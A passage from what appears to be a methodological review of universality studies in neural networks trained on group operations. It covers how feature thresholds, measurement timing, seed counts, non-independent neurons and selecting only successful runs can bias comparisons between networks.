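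A lower threshold for calling a feature learned can make networks trained from different seeds appear to have more in common, because larger sets of features overlap more by chance. Chughtai and colleagues used a low threshold, which inflated the number of key frequencies in their C₁₁₃ networks without attention. Two random sets of that size would share about 2.7 of the 56 frequencies on average, compared with 0.2 for sets the size of the transformers'. Reporting the strength of every frequency would let readers apply their own threshold.

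It also matters when the networks are measured. In the modular addition run of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, the frequencies settled only near the end of training, well after the network had generalised. Two networks measured as soon as they generalise might differ partly because their frequencies are still changing.

Rare features can look absent when only a few seeds are run. If networks learn an irrep in 30% of runs, there is about a 24% chance that it appears in none of four runs. The irrep of dimension 6 never appeared in 50 runs on S₅, but this is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 6%. With 50 runs, a measured rate near one half has a standard error of seven percentage points, so "roughly equal" rates may actually differ.

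Neurons in the same network share its training history, so they are not independent observations, and having many of them does not make up for having few runs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks with each architecture, or about 720,000 neurons per architecture. If their significance tests treated these neurons as independent, the reported p-values of practically zero are too small, although the measured differences between architectures are unaffected.

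Many studies count only the runs that succeed. In a classification experiment with 20 seeds per width, Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with over 90% accuracy. On the six-class task, 16 of the narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest passed. So when they found that wider networks have more similar representations, they were comparing a selected group of narrow networks with a complete group of wide ones.

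Analysing only the runs that generalise can also distort estimates of how often networks learn a feature. Suppose that half of all runs learn feature A and half learn feature B, but 90% of the runs with A generalise and only 60% of those with B do. A then appears in 60% of the successful runs, although training produced both features equally often. Researchers could avoid this by recording the features of failed runs too. This is feasible because Swaroop found clear frequencies and phases even in networks that never generalised.
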